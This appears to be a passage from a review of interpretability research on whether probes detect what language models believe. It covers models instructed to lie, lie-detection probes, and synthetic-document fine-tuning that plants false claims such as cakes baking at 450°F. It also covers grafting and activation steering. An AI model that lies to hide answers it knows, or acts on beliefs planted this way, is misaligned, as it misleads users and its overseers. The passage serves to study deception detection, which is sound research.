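When eight models were instructed to answer wrongly, the labelled direction still identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models did not know the answer to, its accuracy was only 28% to 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

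One of Dingeto's controls shows a problem with using lies as known cases. On two-option questions, another probe recovered the concealed answer 98.5% of the time, but it did so by detecting the answer the model gave and reversing it. When Dingeto fitted this probe on honest answers and tested it on lies, its accuracy dropped to chance, while the multiple-choice direction still worked. Reversal doesn't work with four options, because knowing which wrong answer the model gave does not reveal the right one.

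Dingeto also used unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove knowledge from a model. The direction's accuracy on the removed topic then fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model had never known, so the wording of the options can't explain the earlier success. However, this unlearning method disrupts the activations for a topic, and the accuracy may have fallen because of that disruption rather than a loss of knowledge.

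Dingeto counted a question as known only if the model answered it correctly in every order of the options, so belief and truth agree on all the known questions, which therefore can't distinguish a belief probe from a truth probe. A stronger test would use questions on which a model consistently gives the same wrong answer when it has no reason to deceive. If the model then concealed that answer, a belief probe should still identify it, while a truth probe should identify the correct answer.

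### Planting a false belief

Training a model to hold a false belief could directly separate belief from truth. The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers generate thousands of articles, textbook pages and reports that take a false claim for granted, then train the model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to plant 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One claim was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For comparison, they also asserted the claims in the prompt of an unmodified model.

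Such training might change only what a model says, so they tested whether it used the claims in other tasks. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both training and prompting usually affected these answers. But when another model argued against the claim for four turns, the trained models mostly held on to it, while the prompted ones often gave it up.

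Ordinary labelled truth probes did not show this difference. For both methods, they mostly classified the planted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except when the claim was absurd. The prompted models may have believed the claims, but less firmly, or the probes may have responded to what the prompt called for, as they did on opposite day.

Models may also store planted beliefs differently from learned ones. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to tell false claims from true ones, including claims they had not planted. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods on topics held out from training, missing only the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's original training data ended.

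Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. The synthetic documents used to plant the claims contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up on this. A belief probe could therefore fail on planted claims because of how researchers planted them. The claims that best resemble genuine knowledge avoid this problem, but some of them seemed plausible to the model before training, so planting them changed its beliefs less.

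### Grafting beliefs between checkpoints

Planting one belief can also disturb others. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained a chat model, Qwen3-14B, on documents about an invented AI company, and the model then gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Researchers who plant a belief to test a probe would therefore know less about the model's other beliefs.

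Their remedy, grafting, starts from an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before it learned to chat. They train this checkpoint on the documents and add the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model. This planted the intended belief about as strongly and reduced the probability assigned to Harry Potter being real to 25%.

Nutter and colleagues measured the damage in two ways. They compared the probabilities of completions such as "real" and "fictional" after a question about whether something exists. They also trained truth probes on the unmodified model using labelled examples, then applied them to the modified models without retraining. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of documents. The first two rows give the average probability of being real for things that exist minus the average for things the researchers made up, in percentage points.

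| Measure | Unmodified | Grafted | Chat model trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap according to completions | 87 | 70 | 31 |
| Gap according to the frozen probes | 30 | 19 | 10 |
| AUROC of the frozen probes on ordinary statements in a chat | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.899 |

Both measures rank the three models in the same order, but they show different changes. In the completions, the models came to accept made-up things, and the average probability that these things were real rose from about 6% to 23% after grafting and 60% after direct training. In the probe results, that probability rose only from 45% to 48% and 50%, while the probability for real things fell from 76% to 67% and 60%.

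A model that had become credulous would have no reason to doubt real things such as penicillin. But if the training had weakened the relation between belief and the probes' scores, the scores for real and made-up things would move closer together. The lower AUROC on ordinary statements suggests that this happened to some extent, so the frozen probes' smaller gap can't be read simply as a change in belief.

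### When behaviour is the criterion

All these studies rely on a model's behaviour as evidence that it holds a planted belief, but belief probes are supposed to improve on behavioural evidence. Behaviour can also be inconsistent. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveys how researchers had verified the beliefs of seven families of models used in tests of lie detection. It reports new evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about.

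If a model has no reason to deceive, and its recipes, estimates and answers when challenged all fit the same claim, that is good evidence that it believes the claim. Researchers could therefore reduce the circularity by calibrating a probe on such cases and then applying it where the model does have a reason to deceive. This works only if a given probe score indicates the same thing in both settings. It also can't validate a probe for beliefs that never affect behaviour in the calibration cases.

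### Shifting and removing a direction

Borsboom's account of validity requires that belief affect a probe's score. Researchers can test this by planting a belief in a model and applying a frozen probe. They can also change activations along the probe's direction and observe whether the model's behavior changes, which addresses Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use.

Take the invented direction (0.8, 0.6) again, and the false sentence "Paris is in Spain", with activations (0, 1). Three common interventions would change its score as follows:

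| Intervention | New activations | New score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Shift by 2.4 along the direction | (1.92, 2.44) | 3.0 |
| Ablation, which removes everything along the direction | (−0.48, 0.64) | 0 |
| Reflection to the other side of the average score, here 2.0 | (2.24, 2.68) | 3.4 |

The shift gives the sentence the same score as "Paris is in France". If the model now labels the sentence true, and shifts of the same size in random directions have no such effect, the direction influences the model's answer.

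In the best-known result of this kind, Marks and Tegmark (2023) changed activations along a labelled truth direction and got models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The direction between the average true and average false activations worked better than directions from logistic regression. Mallen and colleagues found the same in their quirky models, using reflections. But the effects were fairly small in the middle layers, where the probes best recovered the truth from Bob's prompts.

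A direction can therefore be good for reading a property but poor for changing it. Similarly, in Borsboom's example, thunder indicates lightning, but playing a recording of thunder doesn't produce lightning.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that this also applies to truth directions that work across subjects. It compared a general truth direction with domain-specific ones, all found with labels. Most of the domain-specific directions affected how truthfully the model answered more strongly than the general one did. So a probe that is uniform across subjects, as Herrmann and Levinstein want, may not track the representation the model relies on most. The interventions also seemed to increase the model's confidence in answers it already had right, without correcting wrong ones.

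The effect of shifting a model's activations can also depend on the context. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction along which shifting activations made a model more inclined to answer "Yes" in simple prompts. The same shift could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

### Information that a model has but may not use

Researchers can sometimes easily decode a property from a model's activations but can't change the model's behaviour through it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studied questions about cause and effect in which the evidence in the prompt contradicted common sense. A direction in the activations still matched the evidence when the model's yes-or-no answer did not, but the direction could not be used to switch the answer.

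In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model move through a small grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes trained with labels detected with 100% accuracy whether it held the key, even in situations not used to train them. The right information did not always lead to the right move; in three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

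Okcu and colleagues then looked at the end of the model's reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Shifting the activations there towards a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random shift of the same size. By contrast, adding one sentence to the text that declared the model's second choice correct switched its choice in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%.

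They caution that their failed shifts do not show that the model does not use the information. The comparison is also imperfect because the probe predicted how settled the model's choice of move was, while the shifts were meant to change which move it chose.

Removing an activation can also fail to reveal that a model uses it, if another activation carries the same information. Suppose a model adds two activations, each 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and answers "true" if the sum is positive. Removing the first activation changes the sum for a true statement from 2 to 1, so the answer stays the same even though the model uses both. Dingeto's ablation likewise did not establish that the recognition direction was necessary.

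### What a changed answer shows

A successful shift is also open to more than one reading. Suppose researchers shift a direction while a model reads the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, and the model then calls the claim true. They may have changed its belief, or only its tendency to say "yes". Other questions would tell these apart:

| What the shift changed | "Is the claim true?" | "Is the claim false?" | Temperature in the oven code |
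|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about cakes | Yes | No | 450°F |
| Tendency to say "yes" | Yes | Yes | 350°F |
| The role the model is playing | Yes | No | 450°F while in the role |

The oven code is useful because it contains neither "true" nor "yes". The test should include choices like this and inferences several steps from the claim, such as the maintenance budget. The intervention should not change how the model treats unrelated claims. Role-play would still be hard to exclude, so the effect should also persist when the researchers tell the model to drop any role and give it a reason to be accurate.

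Dingeto's intervention meets part of this standard. Adding the recognition direction to a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction for the option's letter had no effect, so the recognition direction did more than make the model likelier to output that letter. But it may have marked the option as the one to choose without making the model believe it.

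*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by defining a belief as a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. In one example, the researchers tell the model that the capital of France is New York and then ask it for the capital. As the model reasons, they copy its activations into a separate prompt that begins "Sure, I'll tell you about", and check whether the continuation mentions Paris or New York. The belief dominance of an answer is the share of activations that produce it.

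In Gemma-3 27B, the median dominance of the true answer minus that of the false one was 0.45 for the plain question and −0.35 after a false claim. It was −0.40 when the claim was attributed to an encyclopedia and −0.22 when it was attributed to an anonymous Reddit post. A measure of belief should respond to the reliability of a source like this. But the difference also changed with instructions. It was −0.01 when the model was told to trust its own knowledge and −0.49 when it was told to treat the user as authoritative. An instruction to defer to the user is not evidence about which answer is true, so dominance seems to follow the answer the model is preparing to give.

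Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also strengthened the activations for the answer that the model had not chosen. They report that, in the two larger models, this moved the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, across questions about facts and about what a pronoun refers to. Chance would give 50%. A shift counts even if the answer stays the same, as when the model's preference for "Paris" falls from 4 to 3.9. The intervention sometimes flipped the answer, and unrelated activations had no similar effect.

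This is good evidence that the representations guide answers, which is their definition of belief. It doesn't show that the model came to believe New York is the capital of France, because activations that encode "New York" may simply make the model more likely to output those words. A better test would be a question that depends on the belief but whose answer names neither Paris nor New York, such as whether a traveller from London must cross an ocean to reach the French capital.
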